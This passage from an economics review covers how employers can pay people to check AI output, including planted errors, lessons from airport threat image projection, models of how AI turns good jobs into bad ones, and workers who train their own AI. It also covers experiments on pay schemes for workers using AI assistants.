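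Given the contracting paradox, an employer might want a less reliable tool. Planting errors in effect makes the tool less reliable, but the employer knows which errors are fake and can remove them. The table compares the average pay per task that leads a risk-neutral worker to catch half of the AI's errors.

| Pay rule | AI errs 10% of the time | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for every correct answer | 4.75 | 49.75 | 499.75 |
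| Bonus for a perfect batch of 10, 100 or 1,000 answers | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bounty for each real error caught | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bonus for each planted error caught, 5% planted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Planted errors cost the same as bounties in this example, but they cost less when real errors are rare and the worker dislikes risk. If she values a bonus at its square root, planting errors in 5 percent of tasks costs 2.50 per task whatever the AI's error rate, and planting them in 10 percent halves that. Bounties would cost 12.50 per task at an error rate of 1 percent and 125 at 0.1 percent.

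Yin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated workers on two datasets, a Pew survey of how Americans rated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election and a dataset on protein structure. For each, they estimated a statistic, such as the share of people who approved of Biden's messages, by combining AI predictions with human labels bought on a limited budget. Their design jointly chose how often to plant errors, how large a bonus to pay and which cases to have labeled. Three other designs planted no errors and paid workers enough for an effort of 0.8. To reach the same precision, the design with planted errors needed about 80 percent less money than the others on the survey and about 70 percent less on the protein data.

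These savings depend on the model being right, because the simulated workers respond to bonuses by the model's own formula. In a further simulation, workers valued the bonus at only a quarter to three quarters of what the employer assumed, and the design still gave more precise estimates than the others for the same money. The savings may also be overstated. The procedure that Yin and colleagues print counts flat pay and the cost of planting against the budget but not the bonuses, which in their best design add up to as much as the flat pay. If the simulations also left out the bonuses, the saving on the survey would be closer to 60 percent.

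### Collecting the bonus without checking

In the model, a worker never changes a right answer. This assumption hides a serious flaw on yes-or-no tasks, where a worker can correct every planted error without effort by reversing every answer. With errors planted in 5 percent of tasks and a bonus of 10, she earns 0.50 per task, while an honest worker earns 0.25 and bears an effort cost of 0.125. She also ruins nearly every answer the AI got right. Reversing answers doesn't work when there are many possible answers, because knowing that an answer might be wrong doesn't reveal the right one. For yes-or-no tasks, the employer could mix in cases where the AI is known to be right and pay the bonus only to workers who leave those answers unchanged.

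Paying for the checking itself seems simpler if the employer can see it. Huang and colleagues model workers handing work to an AI, and add a reward worth 0.2 to the worker for each unit of checking effort. More workers then check what they hand over, and fewer types of worker do worse than they would by hand. This depends on the employer seeing the effort itself, not just signs of it such as a click or a logged review.

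Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Pays Off* that people can show signs of effort without making the effort. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough measure of its confidence. They could accept the answer or go to another screen to solve the task themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer either way. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved it themselves. The last group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a bonus of 6 pence only on photographs where the AI was unsure.

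| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer directly. But with the flat bonus, people often chose to solve a photograph and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some must have honestly agreed with the AI, but several wrote that they chose to solve photographs just to collect the bonus.

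The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the flat bonus significantly lowered accuracy and the targeted one significantly raised it. But each difference is about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and with groups of 60 people, a gap that small would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance. The targeted bonus looks more promising on the photographs that people classify better than the AI, where it raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load.

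Planted errors avoid some of this, because the worker earns the bonus only if she finds the mistake. But she may learn to recognise them. Suppose she spots and corrects a third of the planted errors without effort. Among the remaining tasks, the chance that an error is planted falls from 5 to about 3.4 percent, and her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.34. To bring her effort back to 0.5, the employer has to raise the bonus from 10 to almost 15. The average cost then nearly doubles to 0.49 per task, and half of that pays for errors she found without effort. If she recognises every planted error, she has no reason to check anything else.

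Yin and colleagues suggest that employers can make planted errors hard to recognise by altering the AI's answers or by reusing past AI mistakes that someone has since corrected. Past mistakes look genuine, but a good tool makes few of them, and those from an older version may look out of place next to the current version's answers.

Planting errors by altering the AI's answers gets easier as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, changing its answer almost always creates an error, and the employer can pay the worker for restoring the original without looking up the truth. This works for labels and figures, but less well for a paragraph or a piece of code, which has no single right version. A careful worker may reasonably accept a small change, and a large one is obvious. Yin and colleagues point out that obvious errors matter less when most of the work is reading, as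 in proofreading, provided the worker still has to read the text to find them.

### Planted bombs in airport luggage

Airports have long used planted threats to keep X-ray screeners alert. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar operators and factory inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

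An office could copy this procedure, which keeps planted threats out of the final decision. The software would restore the original answer once the worker had responded, then send the task back to her for an ordinary check. It would also have to restore any answers she failed to correct.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. Software planted a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that a score on planted errors reflects how well someone finds real ones, at least when the two look alike.

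A fair score needs a lot of planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, but only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, for decisions with consequences for the individual. Under a formula that fit their data, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 would take about 390.

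A worker who handles 40 AI answers a day, 5 percent of them with planted errors, would see two planted errors a day. She would need 50 working days to see 100 and most of a year to see 390. An employer could still pay her a bonus for each one she catches, since luck evens out over time, but should be slow to dismiss anyone over a low score. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and European rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold.

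Airports also plant threats because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the contracting models, the chance of catching an error depends only on effort, so they leave this effect out. If it carries over to AI errors, a worker checking an excellent tool would miss a larger share of its errors even if she tried just as hard, and planted errors would help her more than the bonus alone suggests.

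Screeners recognise some of the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for an oversampling of hard images, 34 percent looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no attacker would put it. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in trays and 8 percent for images of bags. The raters knew that every image contained a planted threat, so a working screener would probably recognise a smaller share. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start to look for signs of fakery instead of threats.

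A system that plants errors can also fail. In 2006, a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button, but the software did not indicate that it was a test. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*. In an office, a similar failure might leave a false figure in a contract because the software had no record of planting it.

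The airport evidence is a limited guide to AI tools because the machines Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic explosive detection, so screeners searched each image without a verdict to accept or reject. A worker who sees a confident answer first may find a planted error harder to catch, but none of these studies tested this.

### When the errors are still worth catching

Planted errors make checking much cheaper, but it still isn't worth paying for once the AI is accurate enough. For the employer who loses 200 for each wrong answer, perfect checking with planted errors costs an average bonus of 1 per task, compared with total costs of between 2 and 13.9 under pay for accuracy. It remains the best choice until the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, where an unchecked tool would cost 2 per task.

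Below that, the employer should pay for less checking. The best effort is $Lp/2$, and the gain over no checking is $(Lp)^2/4$ per task. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the best effort is 0.1 and the gain is 0.01. Cutting the tool's error rate to a tenth therefore cuts the gain from checking to about a hundredth.

Planting errors also costs money. If preparing and removing each planted error costs 1, and 5 percent of tasks have one, the cost is 0.05 per task. The employer in the example should then stop once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.2 percent. Planting errors less often and raising the bonus would reduce that cost, but workers who dislike risk would need more pay on average, and the employer would learn less about each of them.

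Perfect checking is worth buying when the average loss per unchecked task, $Lp$, exceeds the cost of a check. If an error costs 200,000 instead of 200, this holds until the AI errs only once in 100,000 tasks. Baggage screening is an extreme case, since real bombs are very rare but missing one could kill hundreds of people.

All of these figures assume that a given amount of effort catches the same share of errors however good the AI becomes. That is unlikely, because a better tool will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first, leaving the ones that are harder to catch. The fact-checkers also had much less to add to the newer model than to GPT-4o. A worker could then earn bonuses and a high score by catching every planted error that resembles an old mistake, and the employer might think the checking worked even though she missed most of the new ones. To test whether it worked, the employer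 would need to compare her score with the share of later-discovered real errors that she had caught, much as Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with covert tests.

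## What happens to pay and jobs when adequate work becomes easy

An employer who finds careful work too expensive to pay for can stop asking for it. A worker who used to check the AI's answers closely would then submit whatever looks acceptable, and earn less. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model this choice in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. They find that AI can lead firms to stop asking for careful work even when it is worth more than it costs, and that both the worker and the firm can end up worse off than before AI.

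### The pay that sustains careful work

The worker in the model chooses either high effort, which costs her $c_H$, or low effort, which costs her $c_L$. High effort always produces a good result, worth $y$ to the firm. Low effort produces a good result with probability $q$ and otherwise produces nothing of value. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and pay cannot be negative.

To get high effort, the firm pays $w$ for a good result and nothing for a bad one, since any pay for failure would make low effort more attractive. High effort then leaves the worker $w - c_H$, and low effort leaves her $qw - c_L$ on average. She chooses high effort if the first is at least as large as the second, which requires

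$$w \ge \frac{c_H - c_L}{1-q}$$

The numerator is the extra effort cost she avoids by coasting, and the denominator is the probability that she loses the bonus if she coasts. If low effort succeeds half the time, the firm has to pay twice the difference between the two effort costs. Pay must also cover $c_H$ plus her outside option, $\bar u$, so the firm pays whichever amount is larger.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier but reduces $c_L$ more than $c_H$. For example, a passable report now takes an afternoon, while an excellent one still takes most of a week. The gap between $c_L$ and $c_H$ widens, so the firm has to pay more for high effort even though high effort has become easier.

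### A good job turns into a bad one

Suppose a good result is worth 12 to the firm, low effort succeeds half the time, and the worker's outside option is 0. Before AI, high effort costs her 4 and low effort costs her 1. AI reduces these costs to 3.8 and 0.2. A firm that is content with low effort pays a flat wage equal to her cost of low effort.

| | High effort, no AI | Low effort, no AI | High effort, AI | Low effort, AI |
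|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 6 | 1 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Average value of output | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Firm's profit | 6 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Worker's rent | 2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

Before AI, the firm earns the most by paying for high effort. With AI, it earns the most by accepting low effort, but its profit falls from 6 to 5.8 and the worker loses a rent of 2. Their combined total therefore falls from 8 to 5.8, although high effort with AI would have created 8.2.

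The whole loss occurs because the firm cannot see effort. If it could, it would pay just enough to compensate the worker for high effort, and AI would raise its profit from 8 to 8.2. With effort hidden and pay kept at 6, a worker using AI would net 2.2 from high effort and 2.8 from low effort, so she would choose low effort and the firm's profit would fall to 3.

Fahn and colleagues call the high-effort job a good job and the low-effort job a bad job. The tasks can be identical, but in a good job the worker uses her judgement and answers for the quality of the work, while in a bad job she follows a narrow routine that produces satisfactory work. They connect this to the sociologist Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that firms simplify jobs to depend less on workers' skill. In their account, firms do so because it has become too expensive to motivate workers to use discretion well.

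In *The Incentive Reset*, a one-page brief for employers, Fahn and Gong (2026) advise a firm that needs excellence to tie more of its pay to results AI cannot replicate and accept the higher cost. For a role that needs only adequate output, they advise lowering the pay. In their example, either choice would leave the firm worse off than before AI.

### Who brings AI in, and who resists it

The firm in the example would rather have no AI, and so would the worker if she could keep her old job. But AI makes either level of effort easier, so once her pay is fixed, she always gains by using it. A chatbot on a personal account is hard to detect, so the firm would not know if she gave it up, and doing so would not help her. The firm therefore expects her to use AI and offers the bad job.

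Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey by Challapally and colleagues as a sign that such hidden use is common. Only about 40 percent of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90 percent of them used personal AI tools for work.

The firm usually decides whether to install larger systems, and workers can disagree with its choice. Suppose a good result is worth 11 instead of 12. The firm still offers the good job before AI and the bad job after it, but its profit rises from 5 to 5.3, while the worker still loses her rent of 2. The firm would install the system and the worker would resist it. If she had a veto, the firm could not profitably buy her consent, because its gain of 0.3 is less than her loss of 2. German works councils have consultation and codetermination rights over workplace technology that can come close to such a veto.

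The firm can gain by paying the worker to accept the bad job only if careful work is worth little. Moving to the bad job loses $(1-q)y$ in output and saves $c_H - c_L$ in effort, where $c_L$ is the effort cost with AI. If a good result is worth only 7.5 and the worker's outside option is 1.5, the firm gains 0.55 from the move and the worker loses 0.5, so a payment to her of between 0.5 and 0.55 would leave both better off.

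All of this assumes that the firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fahn and colleagues argue that a worker with bargaining power would be more likely to keep the good job, because a firm that has to share the total gains from the job has less reason to reduce them.

### Outside options and the job market

A worker with a better alternative is more expensive to employ in a bad job, since even low effort then requires a decent wage. In a good job that pays a rent, a better alternative costs the firm nothing until it exceeds the payoff she already gets from the job. The next table uses the example in which a good result is worth 12, and shows the worker's payoff after subtracting the cost of her effort.

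| Outside option | Profit without AI | Worker's payoff without AI | Job with AI | Profit with AI | Worker's payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Bad | 5.8 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2 | Good | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | Good | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Good | 4.2 | 4 |

The firm switches to the bad job if the worker's outside option is below 1. Just below that threshold, both the worker and the firm lose more than 1 from AI. Above it, the worker keeps the good job, and she gains from AI up to an outside option of 3.4, mostly at the firm's expense. Fahn and colleagues conclude that unemployment benefits and other support for workers' outside options can raise total output as well as move money to workers. In the example, this lowers the firm's profit from 5.8 at an outside option of 0 to 4.8 at 1.5.

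Workers' outside options depend on what other firms offer, so Fahn and colleagues place the same contract in a model where firms post vacancies, unemployed people take time to find them, and jobs sometimes end. If AI lowers the profit from good jobs, firms post fewer vacancies. Workers then take longer to find a job, which weakens their outside options and makes good jobs harder to sustain. In the worst case, job quality and employment both fall.

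With the numbers above, the market outcome is less bleak than the single-firm example suggests. Suppose being unemployed is worth nothing in itself. Before AI, every firm offers good jobs whatever its rivals do. With AI, a firm offers bad jobs if all its rivals do, because its workers' outside option is then 0. But if its rivals offer good jobs, worth 3.4 to the worker, an unemployed person can expect to get one. If finding a job takes about three months and a job lasts about three years, her outside option is roughly 3.1, far above the 1 needed for firms to offer good jobs. With AI, the market can therefore stay with either good jobs or bad ones.

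Fahn and colleagues assume that the good outcome occurs whenever both the good and bad outcomes are possible, though they say that norms or corporate culture may decide between them in practice. Under their assumption, AI destroys good jobs in this example only where workers find jobs very slowly or soon lose them. Elsewhere, good jobs survive with a higher rent, but profit falls from 6 to 4.8 and firms post fewer vacancies.

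American payroll data can test only part of this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find no general loss of jobs from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, employment is about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, which fits a model in which firms adjust by posting fewer vacancies. However, the gap is concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, so AI simply replacing workers explains it at least as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these patterns are descriptive and do not establish that AI caused them.

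So far, most of the change has been in employment, with little in base pay. The small change in base pay is weak evidence against the model because base pay excludes bonuses and equity, the part of pay that the model predicts will shrink. A firm that replaced a large bonus with a modest salary increase would appear in base pay data to have given a raise.

A Danish study described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found the same pattern by age, but no link between changes in a firm's employment and whether it encouraged AI use. *Unbundling jobs* (Richardson and Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring pay for particular kinds of work. It links job postings to the pay of about 7,000 American IT workers and finds that some tasks, such as diagnosing system problems and documenting designs, brought less pay in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. The model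 predicts lower pay for work that AI makes easy, but ordinary supply and demand would too.

### Does AI help adequate work most?

Everything above assumes that AI makes adequate work easier by more than it makes careful work easier. Fahn and colleagues support this mainly with studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. Those studies compare different people, but the assumption is about two levels of effort by the same person. A tool could lift novices to the level of experts and still, for each of them, make careful work easier by as much as adequate work.

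The most direct evidence they cite follows the same people across two drawings. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 art students and illustrators, mostly early in their careers, to draw two scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. For the second drawing, 168 randomly chosen participants could use an image generator. Participants recorded their work, and experts who did not know who had used AI scored snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

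Drawings made with AI reached an average score of 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes, while those made without it took an hour to do so. The gap then narrowed, and among people who worked the full 150 minutes, scores with and without AI did not differ significantly. The tool therefore saved 45 minutes on a mediocre drawing but little or no time on the best one an artist could make in 150 minutes, as the model assumes.

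The illustrators responded as the model predicts. With AI, 77 percent spent less time than on their first drawing, and access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes. They were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and this was equally true with and without AI. So they seem to have cared as much about quality as before but to have run out of worthwhile improvements sooner. Only the best drawings won prizes, which ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 yuan, so adequate work earned nothing extra.

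The average quality of the finished drawings rose by a statistically insignificant 0.15 standard deviations, and 36 percent of the illustrators produced a worse drawing than before. In the model, by contrast, workers who coast with AI produce as little as workers who coasted without it.

Chen, Gong and colleagues call the flattening curve a mathematical inevitability, because if excellence still takes as long as before, faster early progress must leave less to gain later. But a better tool could reduce the time excellence takes. Their experiment used an image generator from 2024, so it cannot show what a stronger one would do.

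The writing study that Fahn and colleagues cite fits the assumption less well, because ChatGPT made good work easier too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals writing short business documents in early 2023. Those whose first document had earned a low grade gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had earned a high grade kept it. Both groups finished about 10 minutes faster.

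Editing ChatGPT's draft for longer did not raise the grade either. If extra effort doesn't improve the work, a firm loses nothing by no longer paying for it. In the example, high effort is worth its cost only if low effort succeeds less than 75 percent of the time. With ChatGPT, low effort may already succeed more often than that on routine memos.

*Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer support agents, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 percent. Less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. This decline might mean that the best agents had begun to coast or, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes, that they had failed to adapt the AI's suggestions to their own expertise.

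Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 Argentine adults solve a business problem, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. More relevant to the model, people who relied heavily on the assistant did well whether or not they put much time and effort into the task, so a good answer was no longer evidence of effort. But participants chose how hard to work, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison between people with and without the assistant.

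Other studies suggest the opposite. Cruces and colleagues mention data on more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers made most of the gains, and an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped strong performers and hurt weak ones. The review of AI and jobs describes a sales experiment with 40 agents and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Skilled agents gained most because they could spend their effort on serious conversations, while weaker agents slowed down on the harder cases. The assumption therefore seems most plausible for tools that produce a finished draft and least plausible for tools that take over routine work.

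AI could also make low effort more likely to succeed instead of making it easier. Fahn and colleagues expect similar results in that case, along with a direct gain in output. Suppose effort still costs 4 or 1, but AI raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7. High effort now requires pay of 10, so the firm switches to the bad job. The worker loses her rent, but the firm's profit rises from 6 to 7.4. If AI raises $q$ only to 0.55, profit falls from 6 to 5.6. The worker loses in both cases, so her loss is a more robust prediction than the firm's.

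### If AI makes excellent work easier

Suppose instead that AI helps careful work at least as much as careless work, for example by finding the weak points in an argument or running tests that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. The next table again uses a good result worth 12, $q = 0.5$ and an outside option of 0.

| What AI does | Cost of low effort | Cost of high effort | Pay for high effort | Firm's choice | Profit | Worker's rent |
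|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 4 | 6 | Good job | 6 | 2 |
| Helps low effort more | 0.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 | Bad job | 5.8 | 0 |
| Helps both equally | 0.2 | 3.2 | 6 | Good job | 6 | 2.8 |
| Helps only high effort | 1 | 3 | 4 | Good job | 8 | 1 |

If AI lowers both costs by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. Pay doesn't change either, so the worker keeps the whole benefit. If AI lowers only the cost of high effort, the good job is safer and the firm gains 2. But the worker's rent falls from 2 to 1, because the firm can cut pay by 2 for each 1 that AI takes off the cost of high effort. Fahn and colleagues prove that this holds generally as long as the good job pays a rent.

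Workers may therefore resist even a tool that makes good work easier if they expect the firm to reset their pay. Here, however, the firm can compensate them and still gain, because it gains twice what they lose.

The firm can also look for a better measure of effort, such as a test with planted errors. If it finds a test that workers pass only a quarter of the time with low effort, the pay for high effort with the first kind of AI falls from 7.2 to 4.8, and the good job is again the better choice.

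### Workers who train their own AI

In Fahn and colleagues' model, the worker has no part in shaping the AI tool. Many firms want workers to help train the AI, such as by providing examples of their work and corrections that teach it to do the job as they do. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) study how much of this training material a worker will provide if she knows that the firm will set her pay afterwards.

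The AI alone achieves a good result with probability $\pi_0$, and the AI and the worker's effort together achieve one with the higher probability $\pi_1$. Effort costs her $c$, and her outside option is 0. By the same reasoning as before, the firm has to pay $c/(\pi_1 - \pi_0)$ for a good result, which leaves her a rent of

$$U = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1-\pi_0}\,c = \frac{c}{\pi_1/\pi_0 - 1}$$

Training the AI raises the probability of a good result both with and without the worker's effort, lowers the effort $c$ that her work takes, and requires no effort itself. Her rent grows if training quickly narrows the gap between the two probabilities, because a good result is then weaker evidence that she worked. Her rent shrinks if training makes her own work much easier. She trains the AI as far as she can only if the first effect outweighs the second at every level of training.

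Wu and Sundararajan connect the two effects to two features of the task, editability and verifiability. Editability is how easily the worker can fix the AI's output, and in an editable task training lowers $c$ a lot. Verifiability is how well a manager can judge the AI's output without the worker's help. When verifiability is high, training improves the results the AI gets alone by more than the results it gets with the worker. In the following example, a good result is worth 20 more to the firm than a bad one.

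| | Before training | Hard to edit, easy to verify | Easy to edit, easy to verify | Hard to edit, hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds alone | 40% | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| AI and worker succeed together | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Cost of her effort | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Pay for a good result | 5 | 6 | 2.67 | 3.6 |
| Worker's rent | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Firm's profit | 12 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

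The worker trains the AI only if its output is hard to edit and easy to verify, which is the case where the firm gains least. She doesn't train it in the other two cases, even though in one of them training would more than halve the burden of her work.

The firm can also reach a point where it no longer needs her. If a good result is worth only 12 more than a bad one, the firm earns 5.4 with her and the trained AI, and 7.2 with the trained AI alone. A worker who foresees this stops training the AI before it gets that far. The risk of being replaced is greatest when quality matters little, as with stock images for a blog post.

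A worker who doesn't look ahead can end up training the AI that replaces her. Suppose the firm has set the bonus at 5, and she then trains the AI fully on work that is hard to edit and easy to verify. Coasting now earns her 3 and working hard earns her 2.7, so she coasts and is better off than before. When the firm sets her pay again in the next period, it replaces her if a good result is worth only 12. Wu and Sundararajan add that an AI without its trainer may slowly go out of date, in which case the firm would occasionally rehire her to retrain it.

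The two models reach different conclusions about how much workers bring AI into their jobs because they make different assumptions about what the firm can see. In Fahn and colleagues' model, the firm can't see whether a worker uses a chatbot, so she gains nothing by abstaining and uses AI even when both sides would be better off without it. In Wu and Sundararajan's model, the firm sees how well a worker has trained the AI before it sets her pay, so she trains it too little. No one has directly tested either model. Wu and Sundararajan rely on earlier studies of who became more productive with AI, which did not measure how much anyone chose to train it.

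In the two cases where the worker holds back, the firm would gain about 3.6 from the training and she would lose about 0.4. If the firm promised in advance to pay her for the training itself, both could be better off. Wu and Sundararajan suggest giving workers part ownership of the AI they train, though a firm would have to work out how much each worker contributed to the AI's performance.

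## Experiments that vary pay while workers have AI

If an employer pays more for good results, a worker with an AI tool can earn the extra money by working harder or by using the tool more. Experiments show fairly clearly that higher pay for good results increases use of the tool. The evidence that it also restores effort is much weaker.

### What higher stakes should do

Holstein and colleagues, who tested bonuses for solving tasks without AI, also derive a rule for when a worker will accept the AI's answer. In their model, accepting it takes no effort. The version below adds a cost of using the tool, such as a fee or the time it takes to write a request. Let $P_H$ be the probability that the worker is right if she does the task herself, and $P_A$ the probability that the AI is right. Doing the task costs her $\lambda$ in effort, using the tool costs her $k$, and a correct answer earns her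 $R$ more than a wrong one. She uses the tool if

$$P_A \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda - k}{R}$$

When $R$ is small, the last term dominates, so she does whatever takes less effort, but when $R$ is large, she does whatever is more likely to be right.

Suppose a worker earns $R$ for a correct answer, is right 80 percent of the time on her own, and finds doing the task as unpleasant as losing 3 in pay. If an AI tool is right 75 percent of the time and takes no effort to use, she uses it when $R$ is 10 and does the task herself when $R$ is 100. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time but using it is as unpleasant as losing 5 in pay, she does the task herself when $R$ is 10 and uses the tool when $R$ is 100. Higher pay therefore restores effort among workers who are more accurate than the tool, and increases use of the tool among less accurate workers who find it a nuisance.

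A worker's choice depends on the probabilities she believes. Suppose she thinks she is right 90 percent of the time but is actually right only 70 percent of the time, and a free tool is right 80 percent of the time. At an $R$ of 10 she uses the tool. At 100 she does the work herself, so the higher pay leads to more effort and worse answers.

### A lump sum, a bonus or a tournament

In a laboratory experiment at Peking University, Han and Yi (2026) tested how pay affects the use and benefits of language models (*薪酬结构对大语言模型采纳及劳动生产率的影响*, in Chinese). Their 289 participants, mostly students, did three short office-like tasks. They randomly gave 208 participants an AI assistant and had the other 81 work without one.

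The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three pay schemes. Some got a lump sum for any work above a low minimum standard. Others got performance pay, which rose with the quality of their work. The rest competed in a tournament that paid them by their rank in a group of ten.

The assistant ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, though participants weren't told which model it was. Han and Yi charged participants 0.25 yuan for each task on which they used it, to imitate the expense, mental effort or embarrassment that can come with using AI at work. The charge was small compared with the bonus, which one participant described as 5 yuan per task.

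Participants had ten minutes to correct a school news article full of errors. They then had five minutes to predict which video had more views in each of 12 pairs of online videos. Finally, they had ten minutes to divide a charity's budget among four mental health projects for teenagers, one of which was almost impossible to carry out in the time available.

The table gives the gains from having the assistant in standard deviations. For scores, one standard deviation is a little over two points on the ten-point scale. The last row divides the gain in score by the share of tasks on which people used the assistant.

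| | Lump sum | Performance pay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which people used the assistant | 45% | 60% | 56% |
| Gain in score | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gain in score, adjusted for personal traits and session | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Gain in quantity of output | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gain in score per task done with the assistant | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Performance pay clearly increased use of the assistant, and the tournament probably did too. The increase was largest for the news article, where use rose from 47 percent under the lump sum to 68 percent under performance pay and 67 percent in the tournament. For the budget, performance pay raised use from 61 to 78 percent, but the tournament had no significant effect. Neither scheme significantly affected use for the video task, where a chatbot was of little help.

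The assistant improved scores under all three schemes. Han and Yi also conclude that it helped more under stronger pay incentives, but the evidence is weak. Only 81 people worked without the assistant, and before adjustment the gains did not differ significantly between schemes. After adjustment, the tournament's advantage over the lump sum becomes statistically significant for quantity and for a score that gives extra weight to quality. But the adjustment also raises the tournament's advantage in the basic score from 0.10 to 0.40, which is a large change for a randomised experiment and makes the estimate fragile.

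Among people with the assistant, performance pay raised scores by about 0.39 standard deviations compared with the lump sum. The last row of the table suggests that stronger incentives led people to use the assistant on more tasks without getting more out of each use. If so, roughly 0.16 of the gain came from using the assistant more often. The other 0.23 is the gain that performance pay also produced among people without the assistant, presumably by making them try harder. Performance pay may therefore have restored some effort as well as increasing use, but the 0.23 could easily be chance. The split also changes with the adjusted figures, which imply that people got more out of each use under stronger incentives.

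Han and Yi recorded how long each person took but report only averages across all the pay schemes, such as 383 of the 600 seconds allowed for the news article. Time on that task would be hard to interpret anyway, because its pay rule also rewarded finishing quickly.

Participants' explanations are more informative about effort. One person on the lump sum skipped the assistant because the minimum standard was easy to reach and the charge for using it would only reduce the payment. Another used it to get an acceptable answer quickly and saw no reason to improve it further, so both did whatever was least trouble. A participant on performance pay lightly edited the assistant's budget plan, which is closer to using the tool for quality but still took little work.

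Competition added a reason to avoid the assistant. One tournament participant expected it to give the answer most people would give, and preferred to stand out. The tournament increased use mainly among people who thought few others were using the assistant. Han and Yi asked about these beliefs only after each task, so some people may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. On the video task, people also overestimated how many others had used the assistant, guessing 59 percent when the actual figure was 31 percent.

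Chen, Han and Yi (2026), in *Economic Incentives, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Productivity*, registered a plan for a larger trial that could measure effort more directly. It would have about 1,200 participants and the same design of three pay schemes, with AI offered free, subsidised or at a charge. They plan to record completion time, the time between a participant's last use of the AI and submitting the work, and how closely the final answer resembles the AI's output. Even this trial could reliably detect differences in AI's benefit between pay schemes only if they were about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The unadjusted differences in the first experiment were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

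### Paying for accuracy when the advice is already there

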